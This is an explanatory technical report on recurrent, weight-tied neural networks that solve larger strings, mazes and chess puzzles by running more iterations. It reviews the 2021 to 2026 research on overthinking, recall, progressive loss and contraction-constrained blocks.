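# Recurrent networks that extrapolate to harder problems by iterating longer

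## What does it mean to solve a harder problem by running a network longer?

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called parameters, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the parameters until the network gives right or nearly right answers on a large set of examples. In most networks, every layer has its own parameters, and the designer fixes the number of layers before training. A smaller family of networks applies one block of layers repeatedly, so the number of repetitions can change after training. Since 2021, researchers have trained such networks on small mazes or short strings of bits, then run the block more times to solve much larger mazes or much longer strings. Solving problems larger or harder than any in training is called extrapolation, or logical extrapolation.

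A network that solves a large maze only after extra iterations has probably learned a procedure that it can continue, since memorized answers would not improve with more iterations. This ability is also relevant to the AI safety question of when training produces a system that itself searches for good actions while it runs.

### Feed-forward and weight-tied networks

An ordinary feed-forward network with k layers computes ℓk(… ℓ2(ℓ1(x)) …), where x is the problem and each ℓ is a layer with its own parameters. It does the same amount of sequential work on every input. It can't usefully run for longer, because there is no layer k+1, and repeating layer k would give that layer a kind of input it never received in training.

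The repeating kind has three parts. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write it as

f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

Here p is the encoder, which turns the problem into a hidden state, an array with many numbers at each position of the input. The block r takes a hidden state and returns another of the same shape, so its output can serve as its next input. We write r^m for m applications in a row, so r²(z) is r(r(z)). The output head h turns the last hidden state into an answer. Each application of r is called an iteration, and using the same parameters at every iteration is called weight tying. *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023) points out that the parameters of r describe a single application, so they do not depend on m. An experimenter can therefore train with m = 10 and test with m = 100 without retraining or adding parameters.

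The first experiments, in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), used an encoder with one layer, a block with four and a head with three. Ten iterations therefore put 1 + 10×4 + 3 = 44 layers between problem and answer, a number the paper calls the effective depth. Its feed-forward networks have the same layout, except that each copy of the block has its own parameters. The comparison is fair because a recurrent and a feed-forward network of equal effective depth do the same amount of computation in training.

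A classical recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, so the length of the input determines how much it computes. The recurrent networks in this report instead receive the whole problem at the start, and the number of iterations, m in f(x; m), can be chosen freely.

A larger m helps only if the block has learned a step that stays useful when repeated, and the early networks often lost correct answers when run for too long. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes current looped language models with the same three parts, now called the prelude, recurrent unit and coda, where the coda corresponds to h.

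### Three tasks

Much of the research uses three tasks from *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), released as a free software package. In each task, the network makes a decision at every position of its input. The original networks consist entirely of convolutional layers, which compute the new value at each position by applying the same small filter to the window around it. These networks can therefore take a longer string or a larger picture without modification.

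The simplest task is the prefix sum modulo two. The input is a string of bits, and bit i of the output is 1 if the first i input bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For the string 1 0 1 1 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Output (remainder after division by 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

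If the first input bit changes to 0, the running totals become 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and the output becomes 0 0 1 0 0, so all five output bits flip. Length is the measure of difficulty because the last output bit depends on every input bit. The package has 10,000 random strings at each of about fifty lengths between 16 and 512. Researchers normally train on 32 bits, and *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) still uses the 32-bit training set with the 512-bit test.

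The second task is a maze drawn as an image. Walls are black, corridors are white, and a red and a green square mark the two ends. The correct output is a map of the same size with ones on the shortest route and zeros elsewhere, and an answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right. Each maze has only one correct answer because the generator lays out the corridors so that exactly one route joins the two ends. Difficulty is measured by side length, but this is a rough measure because the generator places the ends at random, so some large mazes have short routes. The usual training size is 9×9 cells, counting both walls and corridors. Each cell takes 2×2 pixels and the picture has a border three pixels wide, so the image is 24×24 pixels.

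The third task is solving chess puzzles. The server Lichess runs a chess engine over its users' games to find positions with a single best next move. The input is twelve 8×8 grids, one for each type and colour of piece, and the output is one 8×8 grid that marks the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating, like a chess player's. Each attempt by a user counts as a game against the puzzle and changes both ratings, until the puzzle's rating settles. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above it.

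They concede that these ratings may be a weak stand-in for the computation a puzzle requires. A puzzle can defeat people because the winning move looks odd, even if finding it takes no extra calculation. The word "harder" is also ambiguous more generally. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) distinguishes problems that need more rounds of computation at the same input size from problems that have larger inputs. Running more iterations directly supplies the extra rounds, but handling larger inputs depends on whether the block works the same way at every size. Longer strings and larger mazes are harder in both senses, so a network that fails on 512-bit strings may have failed for either reason. Chess puzzles keep the board size fixed, but nobody can convert their ratings into a number of rounds.

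### How many layers does a long string need?

The convolutional networks have a hard lower limit on the number of iterations they need. The filters in the prefix-sum networks are three entries wide, so one layer computes the new value at position i from the old values at i−1, i and i+1. After two layers, the value at i can depend on inputs from i−2 to i+2, and after L layers, on inputs from i−L to i+L. This window is called the receptive field, and inputs outside it cannot affect the value.

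The last bit of an n-bit string is n−1 places from the first, so the last output bit can depend on the first input bit only if the network has at least n−1 layers. With fewer layers, the network outputs the same last bit for any two strings that differ only in their first bit, and that output must be wrong for one of them. Such a network cannot get more than half of random strings right, however it is trained.

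With four layers in the block and four outside it, m iterations give 4m + 4 layers. The condition for an n-bit string is then 4m + 4 ≥ n − 1, or m ≥ (n − 5)/4. A 40-bit string needs at least 8.75 iterations, which rounds up to nine. The minimum is seven for 32 bits, ten for 44, and 127 for 512. A network trained with ten iterations on 32-bit strings therefore has more layers than it needs in training and just enough for 44 bits, but it can't solve 512-bit strings unless it runs for more iterations.

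Meeting this bound is necessary but far from sufficient, because a network with enough layers to carry the first bit to the far end may still combine the bits incorrectly on the way. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks of up to 528 layers, which fitted the 32-bit strings well but reached at most 53% on 40 bits. The receptive field also overstates what a layer uses, since *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the inputs inside it do not contribute equally.

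This limit comes from the filters, not from prefix sums themselves. When Schwarzschild and colleagues spaced the three entries of each filter further apart (a change called dilation), each layer reached further, and they could fit strings of N bits with fewer than N layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every position can receive information from every other within one layer, so this bound disappears. But harder problems can still require information to travel further. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies one such task, deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network of points.

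The same arithmetic is less informative for the other two tasks, mazes and chess. A 3×3 filter carries information one pixel in every direction, including through maze walls. The cells of a 9×9 maze span 18 pixels, so 17 layers connect any one of those pixels to any other, though the route between them may be many more pixels long. A procedure that traces the corridor pixel by pixel would need layers in proportion to the length of the route. On a chessboard, seven layers connect every pair of squares, and the smallest chess network in the 2021 experiments had 84, so any benefit from extra iterations does not come from extending reach.

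### Storing answers or working them out

Having enough layers does not determine what a network learns to do with them. For example, there are two ways to compute prefix sums of a bit string. One is to store a table with a row for each possible string and look up the answer in one step. For 32 bits the table has 2^32 rows, about 4.3 billion, and none of them covers a 33-bit string. The other is to keep a single bit in memory, starting at zero, flip it whenever the next input is a one, and write it down after each input. This short rule works at any length, but it takes n steps for a string of n bits.

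Amortization is doing work beforehand so that answers come quickly later. The word means spreading out a cost, and *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces its use in machine learning to variational inference, a family of statistical methods that approximate probability distributions by solving optimization problems. In one of its examples, a trained network predicts the solutions to 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. The drawback is that a single shared mapping is less accurate than a fresh computation for each case, a loss that *Everything Is Prediction* calls the amortization gap.

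A trained network rarely just looks up stored answers. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* points out that amortized answers can generalize to new inputs, and that slower iterative computation should help most when the input is unlike anything seen before. Extrapolation tests are designed to present such inputs.

Weight-tied networks do some of their work in advance, when training finds the block, and some at the time of use, when they iterate it. Weight tying does not force the block to learn a general step. Bansal and colleagues worried that a network could in effect count its iterations and do something special on, say, the fifth, so they designed part of their training method to discourage this.

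*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) applies the same division to optimization, which can happen during training, to produce finely tuned responses, or when the learned algorithm runs. Its example is again a maze. A list of every turn through one long maze takes longer to describe than a method for finding a path through any maze. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore arrive at the general method even if it uses only one maze. A penalty on computing time would instead favour the stored list of turns.

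### Earlier work on variable computing time

The idea that a network might compute longer on some inputs than others predates the extrapolation experiments. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) gave a classical recurrent network an extra output, the halting unit, which produces a number between 0 and 1 after each step. The network keeps processing the same input until these numbers add up to at least 0.99, and its answer is a weighted average of the intermediate outputs. Such a network would tend to compute for as long as it could, so Graves added a penalty for computation time to the training loss. He acknowledged that Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-delimiting networks had earlier used a halting neuron to end the computation.

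One of his tests was parity, which asks whether a list of 64 numbers, some of them zeros, contains an odd number of ones. Without extra steps, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. When the network could take extra steps, with a small penalty for using them, the average error fell below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits to be counted. This test inspired the prefix-sum task, in which the last output bit is the parity of the whole input.

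*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to transformers by sharing weights across all layers and letting each position in the text halt separately. On a set of simple question-answering exercises, the average number of steps rose from 2.3 for questions that depend on one fact to 3.8 for those that depend on three. The appendix gives a general argument for running longer. If a task requires handling the input items one after another, a network with fixed depth T will fail on some input longer than T, whereas shared weights allow the number of steps to change after training. The network was also trained on strings of 40 symbols and tested on strings of 400. It copied 35% of the long strings without a mistake and got 2% of the long additions right, which was better than a standard transformer (3% and none) but still far from reliable.

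Both projects had the network decide when to stop, and Graves penalized it for every step. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, describes methods of this kind as attempts to reduce the number of loops. Schwarzschild and colleagues had the opposite aim in their 2021 experiments. They left out the halting unit and the time penalty, trained with a fixed number of iterations on easy problems, and then raised that number themselves for harder problems.

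## Can networks trained on small problems solve larger ones?

Networks trained on small problems can solve larger ones, at least when the difference in size is small. In their 2021 experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent and feed-forward networks on easy strings, mazes and chess puzzles, and the recurrent networks solved more of the hard problems on all three tasks. Extra iterations helped a great deal on strings and mazes but hardly at all on chess. Later networks solved most mazes of 201×201 cells and one of 801×801. Researchers are still looking for better ways to train these networks. *DART* (2026), for example, changes the training but keeps the recurrent architecture.

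The experiments had one close precedent, which the paper cites. In 2018, Daniel Selsam and colleagues trained a network on small logic problems, which involve deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The network could handle larger problems when it ran for more rounds. It suited only this kind of problem, whereas the 2021 networks have a general design that works on three unrelated tasks.

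### Two networks that differ only in weight sharing

Both kinds of network are residual networks, a standard design for image recognition in which shortcuts add the input of each pair of layers to that pair's output. With 16 blocks, the feed-forward network has 16 times as many parameters in its blocks as the recurrent network, which repeats a single block.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 strings of 32 bits, 50,000 mazes of 9×9 cells and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles. The training loss compared only the final output with the correct answer, so the networks got no guidance about intermediate steps. The harder test sets contained strings of 40 and 44 bits, 10,000 mazes of 13×13 cells and higher-rated chess puzzles. A string or maze counted as solved only if the whole output was correct. In chess, the two highest-scoring squares had to be the two squares of the correct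 move.

The recurrent and feed-forward networks both learned the easy problems, solving more than 99% of new 32-bit strings and more than 97% of new 9×9 mazes. On new easy chess puzzles, the recurrent networks solved 92% and the feed-forward networks 84%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained both kinds directly on the harder strings and mazes, both did as well as they had on the easy ones. The feed-forward networks can therefore solve the larger problems, but they don't learn how from smaller examples.

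### Longer strings

The first comparison keeps the number of iterations the same in training and testing. These are the shares of 40-bit strings that networks trained on 32 bits solved:

| Effective depth (layers) | 40 | 44 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations of the recurrent network | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Recurrent | 24.96% | 31.02% | 35.22% |
| Feed-forward | 22.17% | 24.78% | 22.79% |

Weight sharing alone makes a small difference here, and at 40 layers the gap is within the margin of error. The scores make the networks look worse than they are, because a string with even one wrong bit counts as wrong. A network that always got the first 38 bits right and guessed the last two would score 25%.

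The large gain comes from running the networks for more iterations at test time. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the recurrent networks trained with ten iterations for up to 16, accuracy on the longer strings rose above 90%, with no change to the parameters.

Extra iterations widen the window of input bits that each output bit can depend on. This wider reach is necessary, but it does not explain the gain. Ten iterations already give enough layers to cover 40 bits, yet the networks solved only 31% of 40-bit strings at that depth. Feed-forward networks provide a more direct control. One with 68 layers has the same reach as the recurrent network at 16 iterations, and it still fell far short. Even much deeper feed-forward networks, with up to 528 layers, solved no more than 27% of the 44-bit strings, and the deepest did not score best.

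Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the recurrent networks learned a process that carries over to longer inputs. They think this happens because reusing the block pushes training towards parameters that make some progress at every iteration. A test on shorter strings supports this explanation. Networks trained on 44-bit strings with ten iterations solved every 16-bit test string after only four, one more than the minimum their filters allow. A network that could produce its answer only at the tenth iteration would have failed.

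### Mazes and chess

On mazes, weight sharing helped somewhat even without extra iterations. At depths from 20 to 44 layers, recurrent networks solved 12.66% to 29.72% of the 13×13 mazes, while feed-forward networks solved 7.94% to 22.53%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations (84 layers) solved about half, and with five more iterations at test time they solved over 70%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested the role of reach in mazes, by spacing out the entries of each filter. At 36 layers, this raised the recurrent networks' accuracy from 22.96% to 50.50% and the feed-forward networks' from 17.71% to 26.54%, widening the gap from 5 points to 24. If the recurrent networks did better because their outputs drew on more of the maze, extending the reach of both kinds should have narrowed the gap.

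Chess gives much weaker evidence that running longer helps. In the plots in Schwarzschild's dissertation, recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations scored between 74.1% and 74.9% on the harder puzzles when run for 20 to 24 iterations, so four extra iterations gained less than one percentage point. Feed-forward networks scored somewhere between 61% and 69%. On four sets of still harder puzzles, the recurrent networks' accuracy ranged from about 46% to 62%, and eight extra iterations changed it by no more than one point on any set.

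The paper calls the chess gains modest but the trend clear. The trend is real, but the recurrent networks had nearly all of their lead before any extra iterations, and part of it was already present on the easy puzzles. The chess results mainly show that weight sharing helps a network generalize to puzzles that people find harder, and they provide little evidence about whether more computing time helps.

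### Reading the output after each iteration

The output head can turn any hidden state, including intermediate ones, into an answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues used this to plot the network's predicted probability of a 1 at each position after each iteration.

A network trained with ten iterations on 32-bit strings took 11 iterations to finish a 40-bit string. It settled the early bits first and moved along the string, and the final bits became clear only in the last iteration. The paper compares this to the simple method of going along the string and keeping a running total.

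Part of that order follows from the limited reach of the filters. After k iterations, only the first 4k + 5 output bits can depend on the first input bit, or 9 bits after one iteration, 13 after two and 41 after nine. So in any network of this kind that solves the task, the late bits must settle late, whatever procedure it uses. The fact that the early bits were right early is more telling, because the training loss doesn't reward correct answers before the last iteration.

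The maze outputs also improved step by step. In one example, from a network trained with six iterations, the output at iteration four showed two routes leading away from the red square. The wrong one faded over the next iterations, and the output matched the solution at iterations seven and eight. At iteration nine, a few pixels flipped and the maze was no longer solved.

The chess outputs are harder to interpret. In a network trained with 20 iterations, the output gave every square the same probability after the first iteration and looked the same up to iteration 14. At iteration 15 it marked several squares where the rook on d8 could go, as well as a queen move that gives check. By iteration 20 it had settled on the rook and then on its destination. The hidden state was presumably changing during the first 14 iterations, but the output head could not turn those changes into an answer. The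 plots therefore show when an answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the network computes it. They also can't rule out that the network had learned to deliver its answer around iteration 20.

### Taking the most confident answer

The maze that was solved and then spoiled raises the question of which iteration's answer should count. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not simply take the last one. They found that on all three tasks, the network's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, so they scored the output from the iteration with the highest confidence. For mazes, this is the average confidence over all pixels. If a network runs for m iterations, the rule is:

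answer = h(r^k(p(x))), for the k ≤ m at which confidence is highest

The rule is legitimate in that it never uses the correct solution, so anyone using the network on a new problem could apply it. But accuracy under this rule can keep rising with m while the final hidden states get worse. If a network solves a maze at iteration seven and gets it wrong at iteration nine, the maze still counts as solved at nine, provided the network was more confident at seven. The rule also gives the recurrent network several answers to choose from, while a feed-forward network has only one.

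This probably did not inflate the 2021 numbers by much. Bansal and colleagues report that, at the problem sizes tested in 2021, the rule only marginally reduces overthinking, the loss of a correct answer when a network runs too long. The short range of the tests matters more. The main plots stop at 16 iterations for strings, 27 for mazes and 24 for chess, four to seven iterations beyond training, so they would not show a decline that set in later.

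### How big was the jump?

The hard problems were only modestly larger than the easy ones. The longest strings in the 2021 tests had 48 bits, one and a half times the training length. The mazes went from 9×9 to 13×13 cells, which in the generator that Schwarzschild and colleagues describe means going from a 5×5 grid of junctions to a 7×7 grid. Schwarzschild and colleagues padded their mazes to 32×32 pixels, which a 13×13 maze with its border fills exactly, so the networks had to find longer routes but did not have to handle a larger image.

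In 2022, Bansal and colleagues called this level of extrapolation "quite modest" and tested the original design on much larger problems. They made it wider and trained it with 30 iterations, because all of their networks benefited from both changes, and they kept the confidence rule. The table gives the accuracy at the best number of iterations for each test:

| Test set | Original recurrent design | Feed-forward |
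|---|---|---|
| 48-bit strings | 94.61% | 27.15% |
| 512-bit strings | 0% | 0% |
| 13×13 mazes | 85.59% | 38.22% |
| 59×59 mazes | 0% | 0% |
| The next 100,000 chess puzzles | 78.81% | 61.17% |

These averages exclude networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training problems, including about half of the chess networks. Choosing the best number of iterations afterwards also slightly inflates the recurrent networks' results. Still, the gap on slightly harder problems is as clear as it was in 2021, and it appears in a separate set of networks.

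The zeros are harder to explain if the networks had learned a general algorithm. A 512-bit string needs at least 127 iterations, and Bansal and colleagues ran their tests past 400 iterations, so the networks had enough computing time. The 2021 networks had learned something that worked for a few more iterations than in training and then failed.

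## Why did the first networks fail when run too long, and what fixed it?

The early networks failed on very large problems, and they also lost correct or nearly correct answers when they kept iterating. Bansal and colleagues call this second failure overthinking, and they removed most of it with two changes. Recall feeds the original problem into the block again at every iteration, and progressive loss trains the block to improve half-finished states.

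### How accuracy falls

Bansal and colleagues measured how the accuracy of their 30-iteration version of the original design changed with the number of iterations at test time. Average accuracy peaked after 42 iterations on 48-bit strings and after 40 on 13×13 mazes, then dropped sharply on both. On chess puzzles slightly harder than the training set, the serious decline began after about 70 iterations. It occurred despite the confidence rule, so the networks must have become more confident in wrong moves than they had been in right ones. Networks trained on 32-bit strings also lost their answers to 24-bit strings, which they could solve in fewer than 30 iterations, so problem size does not explain these losses.

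The hidden state φₙ, reached after n iterations, also deteriorates. In the original design, the size of its change from one iteration to the next, ‖φₙ − φₙ₋₁‖, explodes.

### Why the answers disappear

In the original design, the problem enters the computation only once, through the encoder. After that, the block receives only its own last output, so the hidden state has to store both the problem and the partial solution. If an iteration distorts the stored copy of part of a maze, later iterations can't look up the original. Small distortions matter little over 30 iterations but can accumulate over thousands.

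Labovich gives a mathematical version of this argument. Without recall, the block is the same function for every problem, so all problems share one set of fixed points (hidden states that the block maps to themselves). For almost all parameter settings these points are isolated, and the input can only determine which one the state ends up at. As the state approaches an attracting fixed point, the effect of small changes in the input shrinks exponentially, which leaves little signal for training. The argument applies to networks that run until they settle, and a network can still give a right answer before then, as the 2021 networks did. In Labovich's own experiments with small looped transformers, every configuration without recall scored 0% on 512-bit strings after training on 32 bits.

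Overthinking can also come from the training loss, which in the original setup is computed only from the answer at the last training iteration. If that is always iteration 30, nothing penalizes a block that produces the answer at iteration 30 and ruins it at iteration 31. The parameters are the same at every iteration, but the hidden state can still encode the iteration count, for example in a number that grows a little each time.

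*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates this cause by training looped transformers to simulate small machines that read symbols one by one and change state according to a table. The networks receive the input at every iteration, so they cannot lose the problem, but this recall alone did not prevent overthinking in this experiment. Networks trained to answer 32-symbol problems at iteration 32 got every final answer right at that point, but only 61% at iteration 33 and 22% at iteration 64. In a separate comparison, varying the stopping point by up to eight iterations during training raised accuracy at iteration 64 from 30% to 86%, with the same average number of iterations.

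### Recall

With recall, the block takes two inputs, the hidden state φ and the problem x:

r_recall(φ, x) = r([φ, x])

The brackets mean the two arrays are stacked at each position. In the maze networks, the hidden state has 128 numbers per pixel and the picture has three, one for each colour, so the stack has 131. The original four layers take 128 numbers per pixel, so Bansal and colleagues add one convolutional layer before them that turns the 131 numbers into 128. An iteration now has five layers, and m iterations give 5m + 4 layers in total.

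The hidden state no longer has to preserve the problem, because the block can restore any missing detail from the copy. The extra layer adds some parameters, but Bansal and colleagues point out that wider and deeper versions of the original design improve on it far less than recall does.

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* later tested this idea on a looped network for Sudoku. It reports that without the step that reinforces the input before each update, the block passed its state through unchanged and the network solved none of the test puzzles.

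### Progressive loss

Training normally works by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the loss. For a recurrent network, this means tracing the effect of the parameters back through every iteration. Progressive loss traces only part of the run. With m as the maximum number of training iterations, each update has these steps:

1. Draw n at random from 0 to m − 1, and k at random from 1 to m − n.
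2. Run the block for n iterations without recording anything for the gradient.
3. Treat the resulting state as a starting point, run k more iterations with gradients, and compare the output with the correct answer. This gives L_progressive.
4. Run the network again from the beginning for all m iterations, with gradients. This gives L_max.
5. Change the parameters to reduce L = (1 − α)·L_max + α·L_progressive.

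Suppose m is 30, n is 12 and k is 7. The block starts from the state it reached after 12 iterations, and the loss is lower if it has the answer seven iterations later. Because the gradient stops at iteration 12, training cannot adjust the first 12 iterations to prepare a convenient state for the next seven, so the block has to make progress from the state it is given. The starting and stopping points also change from update to update, so behaviour that works only at one iteration does little to reduce the loss.

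The weight α sets how much of the loss comes from these partial runs. The best value was 1 for strings, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes.

To test whether the random starting point matters, Bansal and colleagues fixed n at 0, so every run started from the beginning and only its length varied. Accuracy on 512-bit strings was 90.27%, compared with 97.12% for the full method. They conclude that the random start helps, but the evidence is weak. The margins of error are 5.95 and 1.88 points, so the ranges overlap. Networks with recall and no progressive loss scored 96.19%.

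Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in their transformers. They compared an adapted progressive loss with a control that used the same random stopping points but let the gradient pass through the whole run. All three control networks learned the 32-symbol task and kept 97.9% of final answers at iteration 64. Only one of the three progressive networks learned it, and its accuracy fell to 26.6% by iteration 96. The comparison used three networks of each kind and a different task, so it does not overturn the 2022 result, but it suggests that varying the stopping point may matter more than cutting the gradient.

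### How far the repaired networks extrapolate

Bansal and colleagues tested each change separately. The table gives average accuracy at the best number of iterations, for networks trained on the same easy problems as before:

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Next 100,000 chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0% | 0% | 78.81% |
| Progressive loss only | 11.26% | 0% | 82.32% |
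| Recall only | 96.19% | 82.72% | 82.12% |
| Both | 97.12% | 97.30% | 82.69% |

The networks with recall or progressive loss did not need the confidence rule, so their scores come from the final output. The averages again exclude networks that failed to learn the training problems, including one in five of the maze networks with recall.

On bit strings, recall accounts for nearly all of the accuracy, and progressive loss mainly reduces the number of iterations needed. Networks with both changes passed 97% accuracy after about 200 iterations, while those with recall alone took roughly twice as many to reach their peak. Because each filter has a limited reach, a network with five layers per iteration needs at least about 102 iterations for 512 bits, so the faster networks used about twice the minimum.

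Progressive loss helped more clearly on mazes. Networks with recall alone averaged 83% accuracy, but with a margin of 15 points, so some did much worse than others. Adding progressive loss raised the average to 97% and cut the margin to less than one point. These networks also kept their accuracy when they ran for longer.

The chess gain was about four points, and either change alone produced most of it. But only networks with both changes kept their accuracy over many iterations. On much harder puzzles, all the networks seemed to hit a ceiling, which the paper doesn't explain.

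Bansal and colleagues then tried mazes as large as their hardware allowed. Their networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 cells, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel out of 166,464. The example maze they show took 2,000 iterations, or 10,004 layers, to solve. They also show one solved maze of 801×801 cells, for which the text gives 20,000 iterations. (A caption says 10,000, but the paper's count of 100,004 layers fits 20,000.) This single example doesn't show how often the network would solve mazes of that size.

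### Disturbing the computation

The networks with recall might still be fragile, or might simply hold on to an answer once they have it. To find out, Bansal and colleagues interfered with the hidden state or the input during a run. For 13×13 mazes, the table shows the average number of iterations to a solution and, in brackets, the best accuracy:

| Network | No interference | Noise added | State set to zero | State from another maze |
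|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 27.7 (87%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progressive loss only | 16.9 (95%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall only | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Both | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

The noise test added a random number, with mean zero and standard deviation one, to every entry of the hidden state after the first iteration. Networks without recall never recovered, which fits the explanation that the state held their only copy of the maze. The other networks succeeded, so their procedure does not need a precise sequence of hidden states.

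Setting the state to zero after the first iteration removes everything the encoder supplied. The networks with both changes still solved the maze in almost exactly the usual time, so they don't need the encoder's output. They also solved it again when the state was set to zero at iteration 50, after they had finished. The failure of the networks without recall is less informative, because their layers only multiply and add up their inputs, with no constant terms, so a state of zeros stays zero however long the block runs.

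Bansal and colleagues tested whether the hidden state or the input determines the answer. They ran a network on maze B for 50 iterations, then switched its input to maze A while keeping the hidden state from B. A network without recall can only go on solving B. Networks with recall solved A, so they do not merely preserve whatever solution they have reached. They needed more iterations than on a fresh maze, presumably because they first had to erase a complete wrong answer.

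Changing the input late in a run tests whether the network has an internal signal to stop computing once it is done. After 50 iterations on a 48-bit string, long after the answer was complete, Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit. A flip at position i reverses every correct output bit from i onwards. The networks updated all of these bits, so they had no permanent stop signal. The time they took fell linearly as the position of the flipped bit got closer to the end of the string. This fits the limited reach of the filters, which let a change spread by only five positions per iteration within the block. In a similar test on mazes, moving the end point two steps closer to the start led to a corrected route within a few iterations.

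These tests used problems close to the training size, and they don't identify the procedure the networks follow or show whether a pixel's hidden state still matters once its answer is right. Zhou and colleagues examined this last question in the maze network that Bansal's team released, which solved all 32 of their 9×9 test mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120. When they froze each pixel's hidden state at the iteration when its answer last changed, while the other pixels continued to update, the network solved none of the mazes. Freezing each pixel two iterations later gave 28 solved mazes, and four iterations later gave all 32. Evidently, a pixel's state keeps changing after its own answer is right, and neighbouring pixels depend on those changes. A scheme that halts each position separately, like that of the Universal Transformer, would have to keep updating each position for a few iterations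 after its answer stops changing.

### Making training reliable

Recall and progressive loss did not make training dependable. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024), Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare trained 30 networks with both changes on 32-bit strings. These networks had 32 channels (numbers per position), whereas Bansal's team had used 400. Only two of the 30 exceeded 90% accuracy on 512-bit strings. Wider networks were more likely to learn the task, but their loss had large spikes during training, and some runs ended in numerical overflow.

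Bear and colleagues traced the problem to growth of the hidden state. For each layer, they computed the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input. It was usually above 1, so the state could grow at every iteration. Growth of 5% per iteration would make the state about four times larger after 30 iterations, which a network can tolerate, but about 17,000 times larger after 200. A network can therefore work well in training and fail only when it runs longer.

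Their solution is to make the block a contraction, meaning that it brings any two hidden states closer together for the same problem x:

‖r(φ, x) − r(φ′, x)‖ ≤ K·‖φ − φ′‖, with K < 1

K is called a Lipschitz constant. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, repeating such a block leads to the same fixed point from any starting state. The fixed point still depends on the input x, because the block uses x in its calculation.

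To satisfy this condition, Bear and colleagues divide the weights of each layer that acts on the hidden state by the spectral norm of those weights plus a small constant. Recall gets its own layer, whose output is added to the state. This layer needs no constraint, since adding the same quantity to two states does not change the distance between them. In the shortcut connections, adding a layer's input to its output can stretch differences even when the layer itself shrinks them, so the new design takes a weighted average of the two.

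K is deliberately kept close to 1 because a strongly contracting network would settle too quickly to combine information from distant parts of the problem. If information needs 100 iterations to cross a long string, its effect on the state can shrink to K¹⁰⁰ of its original size. With K = 0.99, more than a third could survive, but with K = 0.5 practically nothing would.

With the same 32 channels, 28 of 30 constrained networks exceeded 90% on 512-bit strings. This is a large gain in reliability, but the comparison favours the new design because Bansal's networks were built to be much wider. Part of the gain may also come from a different activation function (the non-linear function after each layer), since changing only that function improved the older design in a smaller test. On chess, the constrained networks reached about the same ceiling as before. On mazes, Bear and colleagues had to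 train on 17×17 cells because training on 9×9 often led to trivial solutions that did not extrapolate.

The guarantee covers convergence, and the network can still converge to a poor answer. Bear and colleagues demonstrated this with the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. They trained on 15 cities with 45 iterations and tested on 30 cities with 120. For distances that are the same in both directions, the average tour lengths were:

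| Cities | Constrained network | Random tour | Always go to the nearest unvisited city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.99 | 7.5 | 2.85 |
| 30 | 6.02 | 15.0 | 3.50 |

The network learned something that also helped on larger problems, but a simple rule did better at both sizes, and the gap widened from 40% to 72%.

*Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) describes a later fix, which trains this type of network on a second, self-supervised task alongside the main one. For transformers, *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) describes two more, which push the hidden state towards a fixed point. STARS adds a training penalty, and Fixed-Point Reasoners rescale the path that carries the state from layer to layer. Whether a network must reach a fixed point to extrapolate is a separate question.

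### An attempt with board games

Strings and mazes suit this approach because each has a short procedure that works at any size. In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Palma, Santos and Dias (2025) tried it on war games played on hexagonal maps. They combined recall and progressive loss with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of learning a game through self-play and a search over future moves. They planned to train on 5×5 maps to save compute, then run more iterations on larger ones.

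On 5×5 maps with randomly generated terrain, the agents won 93% of games as the first player and 80% as the second against a scripted opponent that rushed for the objective. Without the explicit search, they won about 60% in either position.

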